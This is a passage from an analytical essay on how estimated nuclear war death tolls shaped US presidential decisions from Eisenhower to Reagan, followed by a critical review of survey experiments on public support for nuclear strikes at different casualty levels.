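From the mid-1950s, presidents received regular estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill. A small secret group called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee prepared them for the National Security Council. The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington that gets secret documents released, reproduces summaries of the subcommittee's reports from 1957 to 1963 in *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). In the 1957 scenario, American bombers aimed only at military targets, and the analysts called the extra destruction around those targets a "bonus".

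In November 1958, the subcommittee told Dwight Eisenhower that a Soviet attack in 1961 would kill 50 million of 179 million Americans. The American response would kill 71 million people in the Soviet bloc and China at once and 196 million within 30 days. The subcommittee also reported that the "balance of strength" would favour the United States afterwards.

Told of a projected toll of almost 200 million, Eisenhower said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. He opposed a "100 per cent pulverization" of the Soviet Union but thought the planned level of destruction was about right. Gerard Smith, a State Department official who heard the same briefing, questioned its morality. Eisenhower asked for a study of which targets would best deter an attack, and the subcommittee's staff recommended a mixture of military sites and cities. That mixture became the basis of the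 first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for nuclear war, which Eisenhower approved in late 1960.

### Kennedy's briefings in 1961

John F. Kennedy heard his first report from the subcommittee on 20 July 1961, while the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to West Berlin. His schedule listed 44 people at the meeting, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The scenario was a Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963, followed by American retaliation. In this scenario, between 48 and 71 million Americans would die, and a month later 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China would be dead.

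People who attended the briefing remembered Kennedy's disgust. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said that the briefer spoke as if to a kindergarten class, that Kennedy walked out, and that there was never another such briefing. The last detail is wrong, because Kennedy heard further reports from the subcommittee in 1962 and 1963. The best-known evidence of his horror is a remark to Dean Rusk, his secretary of state: "And we call ourselves the human race." According to the National Security Archive, the remark may have followed the July briefing, but one of Kennedy's biographers places it in September.

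Kennedy also asked practical questions at the meeting, according to a memorandum by Howard Burris, Vice President Lyndon Johnson's military aide, published in The American Prospect (1994). He asked what damage a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union and how long citizens would have to stay in shelters. The magazine took the memorandum as evidence that the military had presented a plan for a first strike. The Archive disputes that, because the subcommittee analysed imaginary wars and did not write war plans, but the memorandum still records Kennedy's question about striking first. Five days after the meeting, he asked for more military spending, called up reserves and promoted fallout shelters, while remaining open to negotiation over Berlin.

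The estimated toll from the actual war plan reached the White House separately. In June 1961, the Joint Chiefs answered questions about it from Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was advising Kennedy on Berlin. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that they estimated the full force would kill 54% of the Soviet population, or about 108 million of 217 million people, although 54% of 217 million is 117 million. The estimate for China was 104 million deaths.

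The historian William Burr (2023) contrasts the resulting total of 212 million with the roughly 600 million deaths in another 1961 estimate. Daniel Ellsberg, then a consultant on nuclear planning, disclosed that estimate decades later. It included people whom fallout would kill in allied and neutral countries. Burr notes that the original document has not been found. If both accounts are right, the White House received two estimates for much the same plan in the same year, one nearly three times the other, mainly because they covered different countries.

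Kennedy received a full briefing on the plan, then known as SIOP-62, on 13 September. The text survives, with its charts censored, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). It lists 14 options, but they differ mainly in how many weapons would be ready to launch. It mentions the human toll to argue against sparing cities. Many military targets were near cities and fallout would spread, so casualties would run to "many millions" even if no weapon was aimed at a city. Attacking only military targets therefore had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

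The Pentagon's own estimates soon contradicted that argument. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) estimated Soviet deaths in a war that began with a Soviet first strike and no warning. It put them at 65 million if the US attack included cities and 21 million if it hit only military targets. Both figures are "many millions", but they differ by 44 million deaths. The Joint Chiefs' wording looks like psychic numbing, but they also had an operational reason to resist a partial attack. Each wave of bombers depended on earlier waves to destroy the defences in its path.

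### Kaysen's smaller first strike

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, used the same toll to argue for a new option. He doubted that any president would carry out SIOP-62 after losing a ground battle over Berlin, so he wrote *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), a memorandum dated 5 September. According to the memorandum, SIOP-62 would kill 37% of the Soviet population if only the forces on alert took off and 54% if the full force did. An annex gives the same percentages as casualties rather than deaths, so it is unclear how many of these people he expected to die.

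Kaysen proposed studying a surprise attack on the bombers and missiles that could reach the United States. He counted 88 targets and calculated that 41 bombers would need to arrive over the first of them within 15 minutes of one another. Fifty-five would set out, to allow for losses and breakdowns. They would fly low to avoid radar and detonate their weapons in the air to limit fallout. The first raid would then kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000, while the full war plan would kill more than 100 times as many.

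That figure covered only the first raid, though Kaysen expected others to follow, and it left out American deaths. If a few surviving Soviet weapons hit New York and Chicago, he estimated that 5 to 13 million Americans would die, at least five times the Soviet toll from the first raid. He acknowledged the uncertainty and asked for detailed studies and exercises before anyone relied on the idea.

Kaysen's conclusion depended on comparing the raid with SIOP-62, a much larger attack. He suggested that the choice might be between these two, rather than between the raid and no raid. Anyone who accepted this had already ruled out not launching, and half a million deaths looked moderate beside 100 million. Kaysen had a serious reason for posing the choice that way, since existing plans for Berlin could have led step by step to general war. But his argument holds only if the president would otherwise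 have ordered SIOP-62.

The smaller toll did not reassure others in the White House. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) describes Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel, shouting at Kaysen that he was crazy. Kennedy was more interested. He received a summary of the study and sent the military questions, including whether attacks could avoid cities and whether a limited first strike was feasible. According to Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, told a meeting on 20 September that the United States should strike first if nuclear war was inevitable and the key targets had been found. The brief record of the meeting includes no discussion of Kaysen's alternative. In October, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, defended the existing plan and tacitly rejected the proposal. By then Kennedy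 and Nikita Khrushchev were exchanging private letters, and on 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a settlement.

The military never gave Kennedy the smaller option, and he never had to decide whether to use it. The Berlin case shows that a very high casualty estimate can create interest in a less deadly strike, but it leaves open whether Kennedy would have ordered one.

Two later decisions are clearer examples of restraint. In 1962, the air force wanted enough weapons to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told Kennedy that even this larger force would leave about 100 Soviet missiles in a war in 1968, enough to kill roughly 50 million Americans. He advised against the proposal, and Kennedy did not overrule him. That same year, the subcommittee predicted millions of deaths on both sides but found that the outcome would favour the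 United States. In 1963, it no longer expected either side to come out ahead, and it reported that neither could avoid very severe damage, even if the United States attacked first. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

### Nixon, Kissinger and the search for limited options

Richard Nixon received his first briefing on the war plan on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office. One aide later described him as "appalled". The plan by then had five main options, all vast. In 1971, the smallest needed about 3,200 weapons. A staff study for the National Security Council estimated that American forces could kill 90 million people, 40% of the Soviet population, even after a Soviet first strike.

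*To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) collects archival records of how Nixon and his advisers responded to casualty figures. In May 1969, Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the airborne command post. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon asked many questions about the "kill results" and obviously worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths". That month, Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wondered how anyone could rationally decide to kill 180 million people, though Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* gives the number as 80 million. In August 1973, Kissinger called it "the height of immorality" to have no option except killing 80 million people.

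Disgust was only one of Kissinger's reasons for wanting smaller nuclear options. He had advocated limited nuclear war in a 1957 book, long before he saw these estimates. He also thought the Soviet Union would not believe a threat to destroy it over a crisis in Europe or the Middle East, since carrying out the threat would bring the destruction of the United States. An option using only a few weapons might signal resolve more convincingly. But according to a declassified 1974 memorandum quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*, Kissinger complained that many of the limited options were "too timid", because a nuclear strike needed a decisive military effect to make an enemy stop. Making an option small enough to seem acceptable could therefore leave it too weak to have that effect.

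Officials recognized at the time that limited nuclear options could lead to escalation. The Joint Chiefs argued that a limited strike could provoke a large reply and disrupt the rest of the war plan. In January 1972, a review committee that Kissinger chaired warned that smaller options could be "more tempting" to use in a crisis, and that it had no reliable evidence that the Soviet Union would limit its response to a limited attack. Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's closest advisers, submitted a paper in December 1973 warning that such options could lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. Kissinger called it a good paper but disagreed with much of it. On 17 January 1974, Nixon signed a directive ordering plans for a wide range of limited options.

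The change on paper took years to reach the war plan. Kissinger complained in 1975 that the plan was "still the same". The 1976 version still consisted mostly of large attacks, and truly small options came later.

### How 800,000 deaths became 18 million

James Schlesinger, Nixon's secretary of defense, defended the new policy in public, saying that the president needed choices "other than suicide or surrender" (*Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006). His case depended partly on how many people limited nuclear attacks would kill. If they would kill tens of millions, the difference between limited and total war would hardly matter.

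In March 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet attack on American military targets might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Senator Clifford Case asked how the Pentagon had reached that figure. Schlesinger returned in September with computer calculations. If the Soviet Union aimed a one-megaton warhead at each of the 1,054 American missile silos, and people used extensive shelters, about 800,000 civilians would die, or roughly one American in 270. He concluded that nobody could dismiss limited attacks as unlikely by assuming they would cause massive civilian deaths.

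Some senators were still doubtful and asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to review the calculations. The office convened a panel of experts under Jerome Wiesner, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In February 1975, the panel reported that the estimates were "substantially too low". It said the analysts had paid too little attention to later effects and had imagined an attack that was evidently not designed to destroy as many missiles as possible. A serious attempt to do that, it said, would cause far more damage to the country. The Pentagon then tested its assumptions and published new figures in July.

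| Date | Soviet attack | Civilian toll | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1974 | Military targets, no details | "Hundreds of thousands" of casualties | Not given |
| September 1974 | One 1-megaton warhead on each silo | 800,000 deaths | Not given |
| July 1975 | Two 0.55-megaton warheads on each silo | 5.6 million deaths | 42% |
| July 1975 | Two 1-megaton warheads on each silo, plus bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million deaths | 57% |
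| July 1975 | Two 3-megaton warheads on each silo | 18.3 million deaths | 80% |

The highest figure is nearly 23 times the September estimate, but it is for a much heavier attack. The 5.6 million estimate is a fairer comparison, because two 0.55-megaton warheads have only 10% more explosive power than a one-megaton warhead. Estimated deaths still rose sevenfold, so changed assumptions must account for most of the increase.

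*Limited Nuclear War*, a Scientific American article by the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel, explains which assumptions mattered. Drell had sat on the review panel, so he was defending its work, but most of the figures came from the Pentagon. Fallout would cause most of the deaths because few people live beside missile silos. Warheads that burst at ground level suck up soil and make it radioactive, so fallout deaths could be four times as high as with air bursts. Estimated total casualties from one attack were three times as high with typical March winds as with June winds. Halving the assumed protection from shelters raised estimated deaths by more than 50%. The Pentagon had assumed that about 60% of people would reach the best shelter in their area and that everyone would stay sheltered for 30 days. The July estimate of 5.6 million was based on a quarter less protection.

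The "silos destroyed" column addressed the panel's other complaint. An attack with few deaths would leave most of the missiles intact, so the Soviet Union would have little reason to launch it. An attack that destroyed 80% of the missiles would kill about one American in 12 and still leave more than 200 missiles for retaliation. The two figures had to be read together, but in March Schlesinger had given only the low death toll.

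Physics Today also reported that the reviewers found unreasonable assumptions and that the Pentagon revised its estimates. In a letter reprinted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Senate committee credited the review with "substantially improved analyses". But the revision did not reverse the policy. Nixon had signed the directive before Schlesinger first testified, Schlesinger issued detailed instructions to the planners in April 1974, and work on limited options continued after the estimates changed.

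The episode is the closest historical parallel to an AI casualty estimate, because the September figure came from a computer model that the senators could not inspect for themselves. They caught the error by asking, with expert help, what the model assumed. Even with no war in progress, 16 months passed between the first estimate and the revised ones.

### Why planners left out fire

The review did not correct a more basic omission. Government calculations generally estimated deaths from blast pressure, as in the ring calculation for the strike on a bunker. Analysts took the share of people killed at a given pressure in Hiroshima and applied it wherever a larger bomb would produce the same pressure. This method works poorly for large weapons because the reach of heat grows faster with explosive power than the reach of blast. The distance at which blast produces a given pressure rises with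 the cube root of the power, while the distance at which heat has a given intensity rises with roughly the square root in clear air. A one-megaton weapon, with about 67 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, spreads the same blast pressure over about 16 times the area, but the same heat over as much as 67 times the area.

*Casualties Due to Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, published in 1986, estimated how much fire could add to the death toll. For 100 one-megaton explosions over American city centres, the blast method gave 14 million deaths. Assuming that each explosion would start a vast fire raised the estimate to 23, 42 or 56 million, depending on whether the fire's radius was 8, 12 or 15 kilometres. Including fire could therefore quadruple the estimate, but the size of the increase was uncertain.

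The sociologist Lynn Eden asked why planners had left fire out of their estimates of nuclear damage for decades, when American firebombing had destroyed so many Japanese cities. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), she traces the practice to the Second World War, when American air planners were mostly trying to destroy particular factories and installations. They became experts in how blast damages structures and later applied that expertise to nuclear weapons. They thought fire depended too much on weather and fuel to predict, so they put little money into studying it, and the lack of good models then seemed to confirm their view. Eden argues that mass fires from large nuclear weapons are predictable enough to include, and that organisational habit explains the omission better than physics does.

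Leaving out fire made the human toll look smaller. It also made each weapon look less destructive, so planners assigned more weapons to achieve the damage they wanted. The targeting instructions of April 1974 called for up to a 90% expectation of destroying some targets, calculated from blast alone. A president could thus receive a plan that was larger than necessary and an estimate of deaths that was too low. Some officials knew that deaths were being underestimated. A 1969 study for arms control talks stated that its own estimate was too low because it left out radiation and mass fires.

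### Reagan's war-plan briefing in 1983

Ronald Reagan's briefing is the hardest case to connect to a specific casualty estimate. On 18 November 1983, he wrote in his diary of a "most sobering experience" with the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and General John Vessey, who had explained the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. No estimated death toll from that briefing is public. In *An American Life*, Reagan wrote that the Pentagon expected a nuclear war to kill at least 150 million Americans even if the United States "won", but he did not say when he had heard this. He also recalled that some people at the Pentagon still thought such a war was winnable, and he thought they were crazy.

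In January 1984, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about shared interests with the Soviet Union. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), places the briefing among several shocks in autumn 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September. In October, Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war in Kansas, and wrote that it left him greatly depressed. In November, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed Soviet leaders. Any of these events, alone or together, could have changed his mind.

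The briefing may not have changed Reagan's mind. According to Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), Reagan hated these weapons long before he became president. In 1981, he signed a targeting directive that required fewer civilian casualties, and he announced his plan for missile defences in March 1983, eight months before the briefing.

### Restraint or smaller options?

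The documents support two readings of this history. One is that leaders learned from the huge estimated death tolls that they must never fight a nuclear war. The other is that the tolls made the existing plan unusable, so leaders wanted smaller strikes that a president might actually order. Sometimes the same person's response supports both readings. Kennedy, for example, was dismayed by the estimates and also asked whether a limited first strike would work.

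McNamara in 1962 and Kennedy in 1963 reasoned mainly from the number of Americans who would die, and concluded that a first strike was not worthwhile. Kaysen and Kissinger gave more weight to the number of Soviet citizens who would die, which they thought was out of proportion to the crises they expected. These cases suggest a rough pattern, consistent with survey evidence that people weigh their own side's deaths more heavily. But Kaysen also wanted to protect American cities, and Kissinger worried about American credibility. The pattern also does not explain Eisenhower, who heard an estimate of 196 million deaths and thought the plan about right.

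Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the casualty figures. Between 1961 and 1969, the Soviet Union went from a handful of long-range missiles to a force that could devastate the United States even after absorbing any attack. That alone would have made presidents more cautious and massive retaliation less believable. The Pentagon had another reason to revise its plans in the early 1970s, when an expected treaty limiting missile defences meant it would have to find new targets for thousands of warheads.

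Every president from Eisenhower on learned that a nuclear war would kill tens of millions of people, and none is known to have faced a crisis with only a vague description of the toll, so historians have no comparison group for judging how the figures affected decisions. They also lack the kind of crisis that would help them choose between the two readings. Kennedy faced Berlin and Cuba without an approved small nuclear strike option, and no Soviet-American crisis as severe as Cuba followed once such options existed. A president's refusal of a two-weapon strike in such a crisis would have been much stronger evidence of restraint than a refusal to kill 100 million people.

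No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but this does not prove that casualty estimates restrained them. *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, by the political scientist Sharon Weiner, draws on Benoît Pelopidas's argument that luck prevented nuclear war in several crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, Kennedy and his advisers threatened the Soviet Union without knowing that nuclear weapons in Cuba were already operational, so a casualty estimate could not have restrained them from taking that risk.

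## Survey experiments that vary the dead and the odds of success

Survey experiments can vary the casualty estimate in an imaginary war, which historians cannot do with a real event like the Berlin crisis. Researchers write several versions of a story that differ in one number and assign each participant a version at random. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the answers must come from that number. The experiments on nuclear use have mostly recruited ordinary Americans, and officials may respond differently.

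### Changing the odds of success

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) varied the odds that an attack would succeed. Participants read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The president could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and in the story both attacks would kill the same number of Syrian civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, while the conventional attack had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version of the story.

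When the two attacks were equally likely to succeed, fewer than one in five people preferred the nuclear one. That share rose when the conventional attack had only a 70% chance of success, and reached about half when it had a 45% chance. Press and colleagues concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judge them mainly by their military usefulness. Opponents of nuclear use seemed to worry mostly that it would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

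The versions describe different facts, so the change in support is not a framing effect. In the 45% version, the conventional attack had a 55% chance of leaving al-Qaeda with its laboratory, compared with 10% for the nuclear attack. Anyone who feared a terrorist bomb had good reason to respond to that difference. But the participants had no reason to doubt the odds. In a real crisis, the difference between a 70% and a 45% chance of success might rest on one analyst's guess about how deep the laboratory lies, and a leader who accepted the figure without question would be responding to that guess.

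Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, varied civilian casualties, military effectiveness and the type of weapon in a single experiment, and found that the casualty estimates mattered most. This is compatible with the 2013 result, because participants in the Syrian scenario were choosing between two attacks with the same toll and so had no reason to weigh civilian deaths. Any such ranking also depends on how much the researchers vary each factor. For example, a drop in the odds of success from 90% to 85% would look unimportant beside a hundredfold change in deaths.

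### Approving a strike and preferring one

Most later work uses an imaginary war with Iran that Sagan and Valentino designed to resemble Truman's situation in 1945 (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). They surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015. As War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the scenario, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can invade, losing about 20,000 more American lives, or attack a major Iranian city from the air. Depending on the version, the air attack is a nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that kills 2 million, or a conventional bombing that kills 100,000.

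Just over 59% of participants said they would support a president who ordered the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 civilians or 2 million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. In Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), Sagan called the support for killing 2 million people the study's "most shocking finding".

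When Sagan and Valentino asked people which course they preferred, about 56% chose the nuclear strike at the lower civilian death toll and about 48% chose it when the toll was 20 times as high. Preference for the strike fell by about 8 percentage points, while approval of the president's decision to strike did not change. Many people will back a wartime leader who has done something they would not have chosen themselves, so preference is the better guide to how an estimate might affect someone who has to choose.

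Paul Slovic and colleagues reused the scenario in *Virtuous Violence from the War Room to Death Row* (2020). Only about a third of their participants preferred the nuclear strike. Support rose sharply with the number of punitive domestic policies, such as the death penalty, that a participant favoured, and supporters of the strike tended to think the victims deserved blame. Both studies fixed American deaths at 20,000, so neither could establish how much that number affected support.

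### Fourteen versions of one briefing

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* varied both tolls. The researchers recruited 2,957 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and divided them among 14 versions of a story. Each person read a mock Associated Press article in which Iranian jets sink an American aircraft carrier and kill 2,403 sailors, the same as the American death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States then invades Iran. Its advance has slowed, but it will eventually win. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives the president a report describing a "shock strategy" of dropping a single nuclear weapon on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. The report makes no recommendation.

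In 12 of the versions, the strike would reduce further American deaths to zero. Participants chose between the strike and the ground war.

| American deaths if the ground war continues | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Preferred a strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
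| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

About 200 people answered each version, so a difference of less than 10 percentage points between two figures in the table could easily be chance. The rise in the middle column is much larger than that. Raising the expected American toll from 100 to 40,000 increased support for the smaller strike by 29 points and support for the larger one by 13.

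A higher estimate also weakened firm opposition to the strike. Among those offered the smaller strike, 48.8% strongly preferred the ground war when 100 soldiers were at risk, but only 18.2% did when 40,000 were. Even at 40,000, just 15.2% strongly preferred the strike, and the most common answer among its supporters was a slight preference.

The civilian toll had a less regular effect. Support for the two strikes differed by four points overall, but the gap varied with the number of soldiers at risk. People supported the strikes about equally with up to 8,000 soldiers at risk, but the gap was 10 points at 20,000 soldiers and 14 at 40,000. This pattern does not fit simple numbing, because the gap should have stayed small throughout if people could not feel any difference between 100,000 deaths and 2 million.

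The choices in those last two rows make more sense if participants judged each strike by the ratio of civilians killed to soldiers saved. One participant thought that "100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok" but would not accept 2 million. Ratios cannot explain the row for 100 soldiers, where more than a fifth of people still chose strikes that kill 1,000 or 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved. Some of those participants probably wanted to end the war quickly, however many Iranians died, or to punish Iran for the attack on the carrier, which they read about before they saw any estimate.

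Support for the strikes at 20,000 American deaths was 10 to 12 points lower in the 2024 survey than Sagan and Valentino found for the same tolls in 2015. The 2024 sample was not nationally representative, and the surveys were nine years apart, so the decline may be weak evidence about public opinion. The differences between versions of the 2024 survey are more reliable than any single percentage.

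### Whether the number itself made the difference

Support for nuclear use was lowest, at 14% with both strikes combined, when the story did not mention future American deaths. It was 22% when the story predicted 100 deaths. Giving a number for the soldiers' deaths, even a small one, might make people more willing to use nuclear weapons.

The design does not support that conclusion. The researchers added the version without a number after seeing how much support 100 deaths produced. They ran it on 30 October 2024, while the other participants had answered on 24 September. Between those dates, Iran fired about 200 missiles at Israel and Israel bombed Iran. The new version also replaced soldiers' deaths with "significant political tensions and public opposition" as the consequence of continuing the war. Almost anyone would find soldiers' deaths a better reason for a nuclear strike, with or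 without a figure.

To isolate the effect of the number, researchers would have to keep the losses the same and vary only how precisely they describe them. One group could read that continuing the war would bring "heavy American losses" and another that it would kill 1,000 Americans, with both groups answering on the same day.

The survey also cannot show whether exact civilian tolls encourage caution, because all 14 versions gave one. It shows only that people given exact figures for both sides respond strongly to a higher figure for their own soldiers, but respond to a higher figure for foreign civilians only when many soldiers are at risk.

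### Saving 8,000 soldiers in two ways

In two of the 14 versions, the strike reduced American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. The researchers compared these with the versions in which it reduced deaths from 8,000 to zero. Both strikes save 8,000 soldiers, but prospect theory's value function predicts more support for the one that reduces deaths to zero.

The prediction probably held. The supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* gives the probability that true support was higher when the strike cut deaths to zero: 97.5% for the strike killing 100,000 civilians, 85% for the strike killing 2 million, and 98.1% for the two combined. Combined support for the strike that cut deaths to zero was 33.7%. Given the number of participants, a probability of 98.1% implies support of roughly 27% for the strike that did not, a gap of 6 or 7 points. The evidence for the larger strike alone is weak, since there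 is a 15% chance that the effect was absent or reversed.

There is a simpler explanation than the value function. A nuclear strike that leaves 12,000 American soldiers still to die has not ended the war, so readers may have judged it less effective militarily and preferred the other strike, even though both save the same number of lives. A better test would say that the fighting stops at once in both cases and attribute the remaining 12,000 deaths to something the strike could not affect, such as wounds soldiers had already received.

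### Adding a smaller strike

After their first choice, participants learned that the military had a "revised bombing plan" with two possible targets in the city. A strike on one would kill 100,000 civilians and a strike on the other 2 million. Everyone could now choose either strike or the ground war. The results below leave out the two versions in which 12,000 soldiers would still die.

| Strike on offer at first | First choice | Choice among all three options |
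|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths (1,227 people) | Ground war 68.4%, smaller strike 31.6% | Ground war 67.8%, smaller strike 28.2%, larger strike 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths (1,226 people) | Ground war 72.4%, larger strike 27.6% | Ground war 60.0%, smaller strike 34.9%, larger strike 5.1% |

In the second row, total nuclear support rises from 27.6% to 40.0%. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* attributes this rise to comparative evaluation. Many participants called the smaller strike the "better" one, and one described it as "kind of like a bargain".

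But support for a strike could rise even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a person has always ranked the smaller strike first, the ground war second and the larger strike last. Given only the ground war and the larger strike, that person chooses the ground war. If the smaller strike is added, the same person chooses it because they prefer a less deadly strike to a long war, not because of bias.

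The other half of the sample provides an estimate of how much of the rise fixed preferences explain. Because people were randomly assigned to see one strike or the other first, about the same share of both groups should have preferred the smaller strike to the ground war. That share was 31.6% among those who saw the smaller strike alone. With fixed preferences, total nuclear support in the other group should therefore have risen from 27.6% to about 32%, but it rose to 40.0%. Fixed preferences can account for roughly 4 of the 12 points, leaving about 8 unexplained.

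The second choices support the same conclusion. By then both groups had the same three options and differed only in which strike they had considered first, yet 32.2% of one group and 40.0% of the other chose a nuclear strike. With more than 1,200 people in each group, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

There is good evidence that a smaller strike gains support when people have just been thinking about a much larger one. The obvious reason is that they compare the two, but the wording may also have contributed. People who had seen the larger strike were then told of a "revised" plan that would spare 1.9 million lives, which looks like a concession by the military. Salespeople and charities use a similar response when they make a request that most people will refuse, then follow it with a smaller one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by presenting both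 strikes from the start, with no revision, to people who had not yet answered any questions.

Carl Kaysen's 1961 memorandum also presented the larger attack first. The survey gives some reason to think that a president would find the smaller raid easier to accept after reading the memorandum than after reading about the raid alone.

### Adding a larger strike

People who first saw the smaller strike provide a cleaner test of the decoy effect. The new option for them was the strike killing 2 million, which had no stated advantage over the smaller one. A decoy effect should have increased support for the smaller strike, but that support fell from 31.6% to 28.2%. Total nuclear support changed little, from 31.6% to 32.2%.

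Thirty-nine people moved from the ground war to the smaller strike, as the theory predicts, but 45 moved from the smaller strike to the larger one, and 36 gave up nuclear use altogether. The supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* calls the other group's rise a "decoy effect" as well, but the article itself correctly rejects that label, because the option added there was the less deadly one.

This test also has a weakness, because participants had already said what they thought of the smaller strike, and people like to be consistent. Of the 839 who had chosen the ground war over it, 796 did so again. A decoy might have more influence on someone seeing all three options for the first time, such as a president given a list of strike options.

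Support for nuclear use also doesn't measure how the new options changed expected deaths. Expected deaths here are the average number of civilians nuclear weapons would kill if one randomly chosen participant decided for the whole country. Among participants who first saw the larger strike, adding the smaller one made a nuclear attack more likely but cut expected deaths from about 551,000 to 138,000. Among those who first saw the smaller strike, adding the larger one hardly changed the likelihood of an attack but raised expected deaths from about 32,000 to 108,000, because 4% of people chose to kill 2 million.

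These averages leave out retaliation, later nuclear wars that the precedent might encourage, and everyone who would die in the ground war. A person who thinks any use of nuclear weapons makes another much more likely could reasonably prefer the list with only the terrible option.

### People who turned against nuclear use

After seeing both strikes, 59 people switched from a nuclear strike to the ground war, and the supplement summarizes their reasons. Many of those who had first chosen the smaller strike said killing civilians was wrong at any scale. One had thought 2 million deaths were too many and then decided that "100k is still awful". Those who had first chosen the larger strike more often mentioned the size of the death toll or the danger of a world war.

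The researchers interpret this as numbing in reverse, with the victims becoming real to people once they reflected. That may be true of some individuals, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. In the group that first saw the smaller strike, 36 people abandoned nuclear use and 43 adopted it. People who answer a difficult question twice often change their minds in both directions. Nobody in this study answered the same question twice without a new option, so the study didn't measure how many would have switched anyway.

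In the group that first saw the larger strike, by contrast, 176 people switched to nuclear use and 23 switched away from it. Ordinary indecision would not produce a ratio of nearly eight to one, although fixed preferences explain some of the imbalance.

### The reasons people gave

All the participants wrote a short explanation of their second choice. Researchers applied topic modelling, a statistical method that finds words which tend to occur together, to about 2,400 of these explanations and found ten recurring themes. The two most common were each the main theme for almost a quarter of the sample. One was that a nuclear attack would lead to others, and 99% of the people who mainly argued this chose the ground war. The other was that killing innocent people is wrong, and 94% of that group chose the ground war.

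Many readers evidently considered the danger of inviting other attacks, even though the briefing contained no estimate of it. Press and colleagues had found the same fear behind much of the opposition to nuclear use in 2013. Readers who do not think of this danger themselves may choose differently for that reason alone.

Revenge was the main theme for about 8% of people. More than a quarter of them chose the strike killing 2 million, a far larger share than in the whole sample. Some denied that there were any innocent people in Iran.

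A smaller group of 108 people mainly argued for whichever option would kill fewer people in total, and 62% of them chose the strike that would kill 100,000. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* treats the ground war as the option with the fewest deaths, but that is true only of the deaths counted in the briefing. The briefing included an estimate of at most 40,000 American deaths in the ground war, but no estimate of Iranian deaths. An army fighting its way to a heavily defended capital could easily kill more than 60,000 soldiers and civilians, in which case the strike might be the less deadly choice.

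Participants also rated how much various considerations had mattered to them. The best predictor of support for the smaller strike was the feeling that killing 100,000 civilians is "somehow better" than killing 2 million. People who rated this feeling moderately or very important were about 46 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller strike than similar people who did not, a difference called the "better bomb" effect.

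The gap is weaker evidence of a cause than its size suggests, because people gave their ratings after making their choice. Someone who has just chosen to kill 100,000 people has an incentive to stress that it could have been worse. Rating the comparison important also doesn't always indicate a bias, since fewer deaths are better than more, and about 42% of those who chose the ground war both times rated it important too. The difference of about 8 points between the two randomised groups is a safer estimate of how much the comparison changed people's choices.

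Another of the ratings is a reason to be cautious about trusting stated principles. Of the 208 people who moved from the ground war to the smaller nuclear strike, about half rated as important the feeling that nuclear weapons should never be used under any circumstances, even though they had chosen to use one a few minutes earlier.

### Punitiveness and gender

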